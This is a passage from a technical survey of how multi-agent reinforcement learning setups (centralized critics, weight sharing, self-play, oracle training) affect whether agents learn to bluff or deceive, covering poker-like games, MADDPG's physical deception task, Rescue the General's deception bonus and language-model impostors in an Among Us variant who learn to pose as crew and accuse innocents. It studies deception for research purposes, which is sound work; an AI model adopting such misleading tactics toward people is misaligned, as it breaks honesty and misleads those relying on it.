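| Low | 1/4 | +2 | −1 |
| High | 3/4 | −2 | −1 |
| Average over all bets | | −1 | −1 |

A call is worth (1/4)(2) + (3/4)(−2) = −1 on average, the same as a fold. Over many hands, the updates cancel and the calling rate does not change. A local critic, which receives only the bet, would learn from past hands that calling and folding are both worth −1, so the rate would not change with that critic either.

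The two critics agree away from the equilibrium too. If player 1 bluffs with a fraction b of its Low cards, a bluff occurs in b/2 of all hands, and calling it is better than folding by 3. An honest bet occurs in half of all hands, and calling it is worse by 1. The average push on the calling rate is

(b/2)(3) + (1/2)(−1) = (3b − 1)/2

Self-play produced this same push earlier without a critic, so adding a centralized critic changes neither the equilibrium nor the circling around it.

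### Why the two critics agree on average

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves this result for a general class of games. The centralized critic estimates Q(h, a), the expected return given the histories h and actions a of all the agents. The local critic estimates Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), the expected return given only what agent i has observed and done, which is its history hᵢ and action aᵢ.

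The local critic learns from every game in which the agent had history hᵢ and took action aᵢ, whatever the others were holding or doing. Once it has learned accurately, its estimate is the average of the centralized critic's values over those games:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ]

To update the actor, the program multiplies the critic's value by ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), the direction of change in the weights that makes the chosen action more probable. This direction depends only on hᵢ and aᵢ, so it is the same in all games that look alike to the agent. The program's average update with a centralized critic can therefore be worked out by first averaging the values within each group of such games:

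E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

= E[ E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ] ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

= E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

The last line is the average update with a local critic. Training has to average over the hidden information with either kind of critic, but a centralized critic moves that averaging from the critic's learning to the actor's.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the result with the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. They get 11 if both choose the first action, −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 5 if both choose the third. A centralized critic quickly learns that the agents get 11 when both choose the first action. But while the agents are still choosing at random, the first action averages only about −6.3 for agent 1, compared with 3.7 for the third. In 50 training runs with each kind of critic, the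 agents settled on the third action. A single controller that chose both actions always found the pair that pays 11.

### From teammates to opponents

Both papers on this result, from 2021 and 2024, assume a cooperative task in which all agents receive the same reward. They also assume that the critics have converged, meaning their estimates are exact for the agents' current policies.

Neither paper proves the result for opponents. It seems to carry over if each agent has its own critic for its own reward, as in MADDPG, because the averaging step doesn't rely on the agents' rewards being equal. That step only requires the other agents' policies to stay fixed while the program computes one agent's update. The betting game is a competitive example in which the calculation gives the same result. If the two players share weights, the program adds their updates, and since neither update changes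 on average, the sum doesn't either.

Lyu and colleagues point out that following the correct gradient in a cooperative task leads to a local optimum that is also an equilibrium. In a contest like the betting game, doing so instead makes the bluffing and calling rates cycle.

Both papers acknowledge that the second assumption is unrealistic, and without it, the centralized critic can have an advantage. Suppose player 1 starts betting every hand, which raises the average value of a call to 0. A local critic trained on earlier hands still values a call at −1, the same as a fold, so player 2 has no reason to change until that critic has relearned. The centralized critic's values of +2 and −2 depend only on the rules, so they are still correct, and averaging them over the new mix of hands immediately gives the right result.

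This advantage applies when the program scores actions with the critic's estimates, as MADDPG does, instead of the actual results. It could help player 2 respond faster to a change in the bluffing *rate*, but it wouldn't help player 2 tell which bets are bluffs. Player 1's critic would give player 1 a similar advantage, because it can value a bluff at −2 after a call and +1 after a fold, however often player 2 calls.

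The same reasoning applies to the hider's decoy. A centralized critic can immediately give a low score to a turn towards the decoy. But if three-quarters of the shapes that look like a hider really are hiders, turning towards them still increases the seeker's reward on average, so its actor will keep turning towards decoys that it can't tell apart from hiders.

### More noise in each update

Although the average update is the same, individual updates vary at least as much with a centralized critic, and usually more. After a bet at equilibrium, the local critic always values a call at −1. The centralized critic gives +2 a quarter of the time and −2 otherwise, which has a variance of

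(1/4)(3²) + (3/4)(1²) = 3

around the same average. Lyu and colleagues use a thought experiment with the same structure. Each agent wins r if its action matches a random observation that only the other agent receives, and loses r if it doesn't. A local critic values every action at 0, while a centralized critic gives either +r or −r, although the agent has no way to act on the difference.

Other agents' choices can add noise in the same way. Player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 will call, but a centralized critic that receives player 2's action assigns a bluff a value of −2 if player 2 calls and +1 if player 2 folds. At equilibrium these values average −1, with a variance of 2.

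In most of Lyu and colleagues' tasks, centralized and local critics led to similar performance. One exception was Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Listening has a reward of −2 and gives each agent a report of the tiger's position that is right 85% of the time. The reward is 20 if both agents open the safe door and −100 if they open different doors. With centralized critics that received both agents' histories, the agents learned to skip listening and immediately open an agreed door. Agents with local critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to noisier updates with centralized critics, which made the agents' policies too unstable for them to coordinate on the safe door.

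This could matter for deception, because a potential victim often has to spend time gathering information before it can catch a deceiver. But the tiger doesn't try to mislead anyone, so applying the result to deception is an inference.

### When the critic receives only the current state

"Everything" can also mean the full state of the environment, without the agents' histories. Many popular methods use a critic that sees only this state, and Lyu and colleagues include the hide-and-seek system among them. With such a critic, the equivalence can fail even if the critic has learned perfectly, because the state may not record what the agents have observed.

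Suppose two seekers in different games stand in the same place, with a hider behind the same wall. One seeker saw the hider go there and is about to find it. The other fell for a decoy and is about to walk away. Their memories differ, but all objects and agents are in the same positions, so a critic that receives only these positions has to give both seekers the same value. If the correct values are +0.8 and −0.8 and the two cases are equally common, the critic gives 0 for both, so the first seeker gets no credit for avoiding the decoy.

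Lyu and colleagues (2024) calculate how large the error can be in Dec-Tiger for two agents that listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. A critic that receives only the tiger's position assigns listening a value of −18.175, whether the agents are just starting or have already listened. The correct value at the start is −16.175, so the error is small. But if both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, it is there with 99.9% probability, and opening the right-hand door earns 19.93 on average, while the critic still assigns another round of listening a value of −18.175.

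In theory this bias has no upper limit, and it can push the actor's weights in the wrong direction. Lyu and colleagues advise against state-only critics for tasks in which agents need to gather information, because information has no value to a critic that already has the true state. A game with decoys is likely to be such a task, so a critic that receives the true state could leave agents worse at detecting deception than a local critic would.

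The bias largely disappears in games where an agent's current observation is enough to play well. Lyu and colleagues put the environments used to test MADDPG in this group, and also many scenarios in a popular StarCraft benchmark, where state-only critics often did best. They also found a game where the bias seemed to help. Two agents had to push a box to one of two places, worth 10 and 100, and they reached the better one only when trained with the state-only critic.

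For general use they recommend giving the critic both the state and every agent's history. The average update is then correct again:

Q(h, a) = E[ Q(h, state, a) | h ]

Individual updates with this critic are at least as noisy as with either of the two unbiased critics described earlier. In practice it still often did well because its values were easier to learn.

### The physical deception task

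Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG in 2017 in small two-dimensional worlds, using networks with two layers of 64 units. In a task they call physical deception, two cooperating agents and one adversary move around two landmarks, one of which is the target. The cooperating agents are given the target's identity. They get more reward the closer either of them is to the target, and less the closer the adversary is. The adversary's goal is also to reach the target, but it has to infer which landmark that is.

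Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with DDPG, a similar method in which each agent has a local critic. With DDPG, one cooperating agent headed straight for the target and the adversary followed it, while the other cooperating agent wandered off. With MADDPG, the cooperating agents learned to take one landmark each.

Lowe and colleagues say that the MADDPG agents deceived the adversary by covering both landmarks about 94% of the time. But the matching figure in their detailed results, 94.4%, is how often the cooperating side came close to the target, which one agent could do with the other landmark uncovered. The table shows all four pairings and includes results from a version with four agents and four landmarks.

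| Cooperating agents | Adversary | Agents reach target (2 landmarks) | Adversary reaches target (2 landmarks) | Adversary reaches target (4 landmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 35.8% |

Adversaries trained with MADDPG reached the target 59% of the time against DDPG agents, and Lowe and colleagues conclude that the DDPG agents could not deceive these adversaries in any version of the task. With two landmarks, centralized critics therefore seem to have made the cooperating agents better at keeping the adversary away from the target and the adversary better at reaching it.

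The adversary's actor was not told which landmark was the target. Its critic could receive that information, yet when both sides used MADDPG, the adversary reached the target only 39.2% of the time, almost the same as when both sides used DDPG. This comparison is loose, because the cooperating agents also played differently, but it fits the theory. If an agent sits on each landmark, the adversary's actor may see the same thing whichever landmark is the target. The critic then scores moving left as good in half of the games and bad in the other half, so the actor learns no preference.

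Some of the cooperating agents' success may have depended on the adversary's narrow experience. Lowe and colleagues also trained agents as ensembles of several policies, with one picked at random for each game. Against cooperating agents with a single policy, an adversary with an ensemble spent 5.55 frames per game at the target, compared with 4.25 for an adversary with a single policy. When the cooperating agents also had an ensemble, the adversary with an ensemble spent 4.44 frames per game there.

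### Does covering both landmarks create a false belief?

Despite the task's name, its results don't show that the adversary formed a false belief. The MADDPG adversary reached the target 39.2% of the time, but it could have reached it half the time by picking a landmark at random. The agents might have lured it to the wrong landmark, or it might have hovered between the two and reached neither. Lowe and colleagues do not report how often it ended up at the wrong one.

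If the agents cover both landmarks in the same way every time, they only deny the adversary information. The adversary starts and ends with a probability of 1/2 for each landmark. Similarly, if player 1 bets with every card, a bet reveals nothing. An equilibrium bluff with a Low card also raises player 2's belief that the card is High from 1/2 to 3/4.

Whether this case counts as deception depends on the definition. It would under Sobel's, since the agents could have left the adversary better informed by heading only for the target. Park and colleagues require a systematic pattern of false beliefs, so covering both landmarks would qualify only if it regularly made the wrong one look like the target. This might happen if one agent rushed to the wrong landmark while its partner moved slowly towards the right one. Researchers could check by counting the adversary's visits to each landmark. If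 it went to the wrong one clearly more often, the agents would be misleading it.

Later experiments have reused this task, so the distinction affects how to read their results as well.

### A message the eavesdropper cannot read

In another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, agents hide information without any obvious attempt to mislead. An agent called Alice sends Bob one of two possible messages while Eve listens in. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve lacks. They lose reward when Eve reconstructs the message correctly, so they need a code that depends on the key.

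In one such code, Alice sends the message unchanged when the key is 0 and swaps the two messages when the key is 1. If both keys are equally likely, each signal Eve receives is equally likely to stand for either message. A centralized critic that also received the key could distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, but over many games each guess would still be right half the time, and Eve's actor could not learn to do better.

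When Lowe and colleagues trained all the agents with MADDPG, Bob recovered 96.5% of messages and Eve 52.1%, which is close to guessing. When all the agents used DDPG, Bob still recovered 92.7%, but Eve's rate rose to 67.6%. Centralized critics seem to have helped Alice and Bob find a better code, and Eve's own centralized critic did not let her break it.

Eve need not believe anything false here. She knows that there is a message and, at 52.1%, has almost no idea what it says.

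### AlphaStar's critic and its reported feints

AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* agent, used the same idea in a far larger game. Players see only what their own units see. During training, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar's value function, which is its critic, the opponent's observations as well as the player's own (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

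They trained agents with and without this extra input. The agent whose critic had the opponent's information won 82% of its games on average, compared with 22% for the agent whose critic did not. They ran this test on a single map, with the same race (faction) on both sides, against ten frozen agents that had trained to find weaknesses in other versions of AlphaStar.

This large gap is consistent with the finding that centralized critics add noise, because Vinyals and colleagues used the critic differently, as a baseline to subtract from results that already contain a lot of luck. Suppose the opponent has secretly built an army that will win 90% of the time, whatever the player does next. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If a critic limited to the player's view predicts an even game, or 0, it scores a loss as −1, which counts heavily against moves that made no difference. A critic that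 receives the opponent's observations predicts 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it scores the same loss as only −0.2.

The theorem about added noise compares action values from two fully trained critics, and the local one has already averaged out the luck. Game results include that luck whichever critic the program uses. Two methods with the same average update can also differ widely after limited training.

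The 82% measures how well an agent learned to beat opponents that did not adapt. It doesn't measure whether the agent deceived them or was itself harder to deceive. A more informative training signal could help an agent learn to use feints just as easily as to see through them.

Park and colleagues, citing a 2019 article by Piper, say that AlphaStar feints by sending forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. Vinyals and colleagues do not report any feints in their paper. Park and colleagues also say the feints helped AlphaStar outplay 99.8% of active players, but they do not distinguish the version that achieved that rating from a preliminary one. The preliminary version beat two professionals in all ten games of two matches in December 2018.

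If AlphaStar does feint, it learned to exploit hidden information, or at least kept exploiting it, while its critic received that information. But the feints may not have come from reinforcement learning. AlphaStar began by imitating people in 971,000 recorded games, and later training penalised it for straying too far from the play it had learned there.

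## What happened when experiments changed the weight sharing or the critic?

Researchers have varied weight sharing or the critic in only a few competitive games. In those games, weight sharing made little reported difference to which strategies the agents learned, while the critic's input affected how far training got. None of these comparisons measured whether opponents ended up with false beliefs. The most detailed study that did measure beliefs, on a game called Rescue the General, instead varied a bonus for misleading other players.

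### The six stages of hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek agents went through six stages of strategy. At first, seekers chased and hiders ran. After about 25 million games, hiders learned to build shelters by locking boxes in place. Seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games after that, hiders had learned to drag the ramps away and lock them. By 380 million games, seekers had found that they could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. Hiders responded by locking every box before building shelters.

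When the researchers gave each agent its own weights instead of shared ones, the agents went through the same six stages but needed more experience to reach them. The agents therefore didn't need shared weights to discover any of these strategies.

Changing the critic had a larger effect than changing the weight sharing. When the critic was given only the agent's own observations instead of the full state, training never got past ramp use, the third stage, on the same computing budget. A longer run might have gone further. Still, hiders trained with a full-state critic learned more elaborate ways of staying out of sight, when they should have hidden less well if such a critic made hiding pointless.

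Hiding and building shelters are forms of concealment, but not clearly deception. A seeker outside a locked shelter may know where the hiders are and still lose, because the reward depends only on line of sight. Building an empty shelter to draw seekers away would be deceptive, but none of the six stages involves this.

### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues designed Rescue the General to give players a reason to mislead each other about their roles. In the main scenario, four blue players know which direction a general is in and must drag the general to the edge of the map, which takes two of them. One red player has to find and shoot the general first. One green player harvests trees and has no stake in the outcome. Players see only five or six tiles around them. The red player can see the team of anyone in view, but blue and green players cannot, so a blue player doesn't know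 who its teammates are. Red and blue score 10 for a win and -10 for a loss.

One network plays all three roles. From a player's own observations and memory, it produces separate action probabilities for a red, a green and a blue player in that situation. The player acts on the probabilities for its real role, and training adjusts only that output and the layers beneath it. The main experiments use a local critic.

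A second network, which runs only during training, predicts the other players' roles and also what they predict about the player's own role. The program uses these predictions to calculate a bonus for red:

bonus = −log( π_red(a) / Σ_z P(z) π_z(a) )

Here P(z) is red's estimate of the probability an observer assigns to red having role z, and π_z(a) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a. A Bayesian observer would multiply its belief that the player is red by the fraction. The bonus is positive when an action lowers that belief.

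Suppose a blue player estimates from head counts that a stranger has a 20% chance of being red, 20% green and 60% blue. The calculation below uses made-up action probabilities to find the bonus.

| Red's action | Probability if red, green, blue | Observer's belief in red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots towards the general | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 20% → 56% | −1.02 |
| Walks up to a tree | 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 20% → 11% | +0.59 |

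An equilibrium bluff in the betting game would earn a bonus of 0.69, because it halves player 2's belief that the card is Low.

Aitchison and colleagues trained four sets of agents with the bonus and four without, and set the bonus so that it made up roughly a quarter of red's reward. The table gives the results at the end of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
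|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue players gave to true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Aitchison and colleagues give a figure of 0.659 for a blue player that knows its own role and guesses the others' from the number of players in each role. They conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. That conclusion seems poorly supported, because 0.659 lies inside both confidence intervals. The figure is also hard to reproduce. Guessing from the head counts, a blue player would assign a probability of 0.6 to the true role of each of the three other blue players, and 0.2 to the true roles of the red and green players. With a probability of 1 for its own role, the ordinary average is 0.53, and the geometric average, the kind the researchers report, is 0.45.

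The fall from 0.707 to 0.617 is better evidence that the bonus worked, although the intervals overlap. It comes from training games, in which blue shared a network with red and had faced the same red policy all along, but neither fact seems to have protected blue. However, the second network made these predictions, using separate weights from those that choose blue's actions. The predictions show what a network could infer from blue's observations, which may differ from what blue acted on.

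Red's scores come from test games against opponents from all eight runs. If every game had ended in a win or a loss, the change would mean red won about 14% of games instead of 6%.

### Why did red not deceive without the bonus?

The researchers also calculated the bonus for players who never received it, to measure how deceptive they were. Blue players acted honestly, which makes sense because they have to recognise each other. Red players without the bonus did not become deceptive either. Green began honestly but became increasingly deceptive, although nothing directly rewarded it for this.

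Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red learned to pass as green, so green had to avoid looking green to escape attacks by blue. This could explain the runs in which red had the bonus. In the other runs, red wasn't deceptive, and green players may have been safer when blue players mistook them for teammates.

Deception may have gained red almost nothing against opponents with enough training against it. Red scored higher with the bonus, but half the runs that supplied its test opponents had no deceptive red player, so the blue players from those runs had never trained against one. Blue took longer to learn to beat deceptive players but eventually did just as well.

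Deception may also have been hard to discover. To benefit from it, red has to behave like another role for a long stretch and then find and shoot the general, and it gets no reward until the game ends. In the betting game, by contrast, a bluff is rewarded in the same hand. The bonus rewards each misleading action immediately, and red did learn to mislead once it had the bonus. That result is consistent with an exploration problem, but also with a reward for deception that was too small without the bonus.

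The shared network is the least convincing explanation. Both red and green learned to mislead while using it, red with the bonus and green without. The cancellation that Nie and colleagues proved doesn't apply, because the program scores red's output only on red's reward. Interference remains possible, since four blue players supply training experience for every red one. But when Aitchison and colleagues used separate models for the roles, training took longer and the results differed little.

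The researchers also tried a value estimate based on all players' observations and found no significant difference in the estimates. This doesn't settle whether the agents would have behaved differently. The researchers made both checks while choosing a design and report no figures for either, so these were not controlled tests of deception.

### Two studies of the physical deception task

Deception can also be hard to learn in the physical deception task, in which agents try to keep an adversary from working out which landmark is the target. Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, trained a single network to control the whole cooperating team. When they rewarded the team only for keeping the adversary away from the target, it learned no reasonable behaviour. They then trained it to cover all the landmarks before phasing in the deception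 reward. This worked until deception made up half of the reward, when training failed again.

The agent assigned to the target learned to hover a short distance from it. With two cooperating agents, raising the share of the deception reward from 10% to 40% cut the average number of times the adversary selected the target from 19.8 to 11.6. It also cut the number of steps per game that the team spent properly covering the landmarks from 38.5 to 14.4.

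Hanging back looks more like deception than covering both landmarks equally does, because it makes the wrong landmark look more important. But the adversary in these results followed a fixed rule of heading for whichever landmark had an agent closest to it. A learning adversary could come to treat the agent hanging back as a sign of the target. Since the adversary had no network, the study can't show what happens when deceiver and victim share one.

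*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) trained both sides in turn, holding one side's policy fixed while the other's learned for 100,000 steps. Part of each network was trained on the correct answer to predict explicitly which landmark was the target. Some agents also earned a reward for predicting other agents' beliefs.

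| Who earned the prediction reward | Cooperating agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Cooperating agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Each side did better when it was rewarded for predicting another agent's beliefs. Cooperating agents with this reward sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, and an adversary with it moved more decisively. But an agent can predict a true belief as well as a false one, so the reward doesn't specifically favour deception. Oguntola and colleagues had the adversary's stated beliefs available but report rewards, which don't show whether the adversary was wrong about the target or just unsure. Every version used the same training method with a centralized critic, so the differences between them don't show what effect the critic had.

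### Comparisons that changed the critic or the opponents

A game similar to *Among Us* provides the clearest sign that extra training information can help potential victims. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) trained one impostor and four crew members, and each agent always played the same role. The crew must refuel a ship while the impostor tries to freeze them, and players can vote to remove a suspect.

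With ordinary agents, all ten runs ended with the impostor winning, mostly by freezing the crew. The researchers then gave the critic every player's hidden role and distance, and trained each agent's memory to predict the roles. With both changes, the impostor dominated only five of ten runs. The crew won the other five, mainly by voting in three and by refuelling in two.

Kopparapu and colleagues did not test role prediction separately from the critic that knew the roles. Role prediction seems more likely to have helped with detection, because it directly trains the actor's network to pick up clues from its own observations. With only the critic, the actor would still have to learn to find those clues through reward. In the runs the crew eventually won, role predictions improved early in training. By the end, they were about equally accurate across runs, presumably because the impostors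 had improved too.

A more recent paper, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026), did compare how well different critics work in games where bluffing matters. Fan and Farina trained agents on Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice that others can't see, and on two board games with hidden moves. One method used a local critic and others used a centralized one. They calculated each agent's exploitability, which is how much players could gain on average by switching to a perfect reply.

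The paper's own method, VRPO, was at least 15% less exploitable than any other method tested. It has a centralized critic, but so does one of the methods it beat, so the critic's extra information alone doesn't explain the improvement. VRPO also removes some of the luck from each score. In the betting game, it would average over player 2's known calling rate, so at equilibrium every bluff would score −1 whether or not player 2 happened to call.

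Fan and Farina did not count bluffs, and low exploitability does not indicate honesty. In the betting game, exploitability reaches zero only when player 1 bluffs with a third of its Low cards. If an agent bluffs less often than that, a centralized critic that brings it closer to equilibrium should therefore make it bluff more.

Other recent experiments changed one setup at a time but did not study deception. *MARSHAL* (2025) compared language models trained by self-play with models trained against a fixed opponent. After training on tic-tac-toe, the fixed-opponent model was better at that game, scoring 88.0 to 75.3 when it moved first. In Leduc poker, which neither model had trained on, the self-play model did better moving first (58.4 to 47.4) and worse moving second (27.7 to 35.6). *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested an attack that blocks some of an agent's actions during self-play.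 The attack still worked when the agents had separate networks, so weight sharing wasn't the cause.

### An experiment that would separate the three setups

A direct test would vary weight sharing, the source of opponents and the critic's input independently, and measure what the victims believe. With two versions of each factor, the test would have eight conditions.

| What varies | Version 1 | Version 2 |
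|---|---|---|
| Networks | One network learns all the roles | Each role has its own network |
| Opponents | From the same training run | From other runs in the same condition |
| Critic's input | The agent's own history | Every agent's history |

In ordinary self-play, one network learns every role and plays against copies of itself from the same run. If its opponents come from other runs, the network can still learn every role but never plays against a copy of itself. Comparing the two setups would separate the effect of learning both sides of a trick from the effect of facing a copy.

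The eight conditions should use the same number of games per role, the same total network size and the same method of scoring actions. Researchers should compare agents both after equal training and after their play has levelled off, because a better-informed critic may only speed up learning.

Beliefs are harder to measure, but *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a practical way to measure them in language models playing a version of *Among Us*. After every message, the program asks each crew member whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to the real impostor. Impostors receive a higher reward when a message lowers that probability. They learned to talk like crew members and accuse innocent players, and crew members sometimes believed them.

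But the program also used these answers to train the crew to find the impostor. In a controlled test, that training would improve the ability being measured. A separate predictor could instead estimate the victim's beliefs from its memory without changing its network. The researchers could then rerun the game from the same point, change the deceiver's action, and compare the victim's resulting beliefs, as Sobel's definition requires. They should record whether the victim became confident in something false or only less sure of the truth.

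Sarkar and colleagues also found that crew members trained together sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out anyone who spoke. This strategy won nearly every game at first but would fail with a crew member who didn't know the rule. They prevented it by keeping one crew member's policy fixed. The eight conditions would need a similar safeguard, or a convention known only to agents trained together could be mistaken for skill at detecting deception.

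The betting game would be a good first test because its equilibrium is known. If training settles at that equilibrium, all eight conditions should produce a bluffing rate of 1/3 and a belief of 3/4 after a bet. A game like Rescue the General could come next, with more runs than the original. Four runs gave an uncertainty of about ±0.08 in blue's beliefs, so 16 runs should give about ±0.04. With 16 runs in each of the eight conditions, each version of a setup would have 64 runs, which should reduce the uncertainty to roughly ±0.02.

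Some additional runs should include the deception bonus. If red misled blue in all eight conditions with the bonus but in none without it, the likely causes of the lack of deception without the bonus would be a small payoff or the difficulty of learning, rather than the choice of network, opponents or critic.

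## Which changes to training do remove the room for deception?

An agent that plans as if everyone could see its card will not bluff in the betting game, because it expects player 2 to call every bluff. Developers can also remove the motive for deception by changing the rewards, or remove the hidden information by giving each actor the others' observations. All of these changes have drawbacks. Some other methods give agents full information only at the start of training, and bluffing can return once they lose it.

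### Planning as if all cards were visible

A card-playing program can deal the unseen cards at random many times, find the best move in each deal as if every player could see every card, and choose the move with the best average result. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) examines why this method often works well despite its known flaws.

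Suppose player 1 uses it. In the planner's calculations, player 2 folds when the card is High and calls when it is Low.

| Player 1's card | Check | Bet, as the planner values it | Bet, on average against an equilibrium player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | +1 | +1 | +5/3 |
| Low | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The planner therefore always checks with Low. With High, it rates betting and checking equally. Even if it bets every High card, an opponent who knows its policy will fold to every bet, so the planner averages 0, while an equilibrium player would average 1/3. Simulating more deals wouldn't help, because player 1 already knows the only hidden card and every simulated deal wrongly assumes that player 2 can see it too.

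A centralized critic may also receive the card, but it scores the replies of a player 2 whose actor saw only the bet. At equilibrium, a bluff therefore still averages −1, the same as a check. The planner replaces that opponent with one who sees the card, so it assigns every bluff a value of −2. The critic doesn't remove bluffing because it doesn't change what player 1 expects player 2 to do.

*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) describes the same mistake in a game where each player hides a ship. If the search starts only from positions that the player considers possible, the player's ship is in the same place in all of them, so the simulated opponent shoots at it. The search avoids this mistake if it starts from every position that the opponent might consider possible. In the betting game, the same correction would make bluffing worthwhile again,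 because the simulated player 2 would have to treat High and Low bets alike.

Other corrections would not make the planner bluff. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) addresses a different flaw, in which a planner assumes it can choose a separate move for each deal although it can't tell the deals apart. But the algorithm still assumes that the opponents have perfect information, so a player 1 using it should still assign no value to bluffing.

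How much such planning weakens play varies from game to game. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes a bridge program whose card play was roughly as good as a human expert's. It solved 100 of 180 test deals, compared with 33 for a rival program. However, a program that plans this way never chooses a move to gather information. If one line of play works wherever a missing queen is and another only postpones the guess, the program rates them equally, because its calculations assume the queen will be visible by the next decision.

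In the card game skat, Long and colleagues estimate that the planner's errors over the last three tricks lose it only 0.063 tournament points per deal. In Kuhn poker, a planner moving second won 0.056 bets per game against an equilibrium player, as much as perfect play would have earned, but lost 0.166 against an opponent who used the best reply to its policy. Long and colleagues attribute such differences partly to how quickly hidden cards are revealed. Skat players reveal cards in each trick, whereas poker players reveal nothing until the end. The planner's failure to account for bluffing therefore seems to do the least harm in games where hidden cards are revealed quickly.

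Full-information planning doesn't protect an agent from other bluffers. A planner playing as player 2 still has to guess the card behind a bet. If it deals High and Low equally often when planning, calling appears to average 0 and folding −1, so it always calls. It then loses 1/2 per hand to an opponent who bets only with High.

### Starting with full information and taking it away

To train Suphx, a program for the four-player tile game mahjong, Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) started with an "oracle" agent that could see the other players' tiles and the tiles still in the wall. They then randomly hid pieces of this extra information, keeping each with probability γ, and gradually lowered γ from 1 to 0. Training continued after the agent could see only what an ordinary player sees.

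The betting game suggests what this could do to bluffing. Suppose player 2 sees the card with probability γ, and player 1 doesn't know when. Player 2 calls every bluff it can see and calls other bets with probability c. A bluff is then worth

−2γ + (1 − γ)(1 − 3c)

Even if player 2 folds to every unseen card (c = 0), bluffing is worth 1 − 3γ. Checking is worth −1, so bluffing is better only when γ is below 2/3.

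| Chance that player 2 sees the card (γ) | Equilibrium bluffing rate | Calling rate when player 2 can't see the card |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An agent trained this way would first learn to be honest and later have a reason to bluff. Whether it learned to bluff would depend on how often it still tried bluffing. Li and colleagues adjusted training to keep the agent's choices varied, which should help it keep trying. But they also cut the size of the updates to a tenth once the agent could no longer see the hidden tiles, which would slow any relearning. Without this cut and a filter on outdated training data, further training was unstable and brought no improvement.

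Suphx reached a higher rank than 99.99% of ranked human players on the mahjong site Tenhou. In a separate comparison, an agent trained with the fading oracle outperformed one trained without it for the same number of games. Li and colleagues don't report whether Suphx learned to bluff.

### Imitating a planner that sees everything

Training a student network by imitation could permanently suppress bluffing, because the student copies moves chosen by a planner that sees the full game state. Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner*, tested this approach on two video games, Clash Royale and Pommerman. The student plays both sides using only what each player can see. At every step, the planner works out which move it would make, and the student learns to predict that choice from its own limited view.

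In the betting game, the planner would check with every Low card, so the student would stop bluffing. Every bet in its practice games would then come from a High card, and the planner would always recommend a fold. Player 1 would be honest and player 2 would fold to every bet, so a newcomer could bluff with every Low card and win 1 on every hand.

After 300 training battles in Clash Royale, the student won 71.4% of games against a strong agent trained on human play, but only 6.6% against the planner, which could see the student's cards. Boney and colleagues point out that players can deceive opponents by holding cards back until late in the game, which they compare to bluffing. A planner should gain no surprise from this when its simulated opponent already sees those cards. The student might still hold cards back for other reasons, such as saving resources, and Boney and colleagues don't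 report how often it did. They concede that averaging the planner's choices over different hidden states isn't optimal.

A network can also learn the planner's *evaluations* instead of its moves. In *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024) trained networks to predict the average full-information value of a position. In a chess variant with hidden moves, they found that sampling about three possible boards per position made the best use of a fixed budget. They warn that it is trivial to construct games in which such averages mislead. The betting game is an example, because the network would learn that a bluff is worth −2.

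Suphx's method differs from both because the agent keeps learning from real results after it can no longer see the hidden tiles. It can therefore discover that an opponent may fold to a weak hand they can't see.

### Sharing the reward with the victim

If both players in the betting game receive the sum of their winnings, their reward is always zero, so neither bluffing nor playing well gains them anything. A shared reward is more useful when the agents have something to gain together.

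*Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) gives an example in which two agents have to guess a hidden bit. Each sees the bit with probability λ, and they exchange messages before guessing. Suppose only the sender has seen the bit and the receiver believes its message.

| Message | Sender's reward | Receiver's reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | c | c | 2c |
| False | 1 | −1 | 0 |

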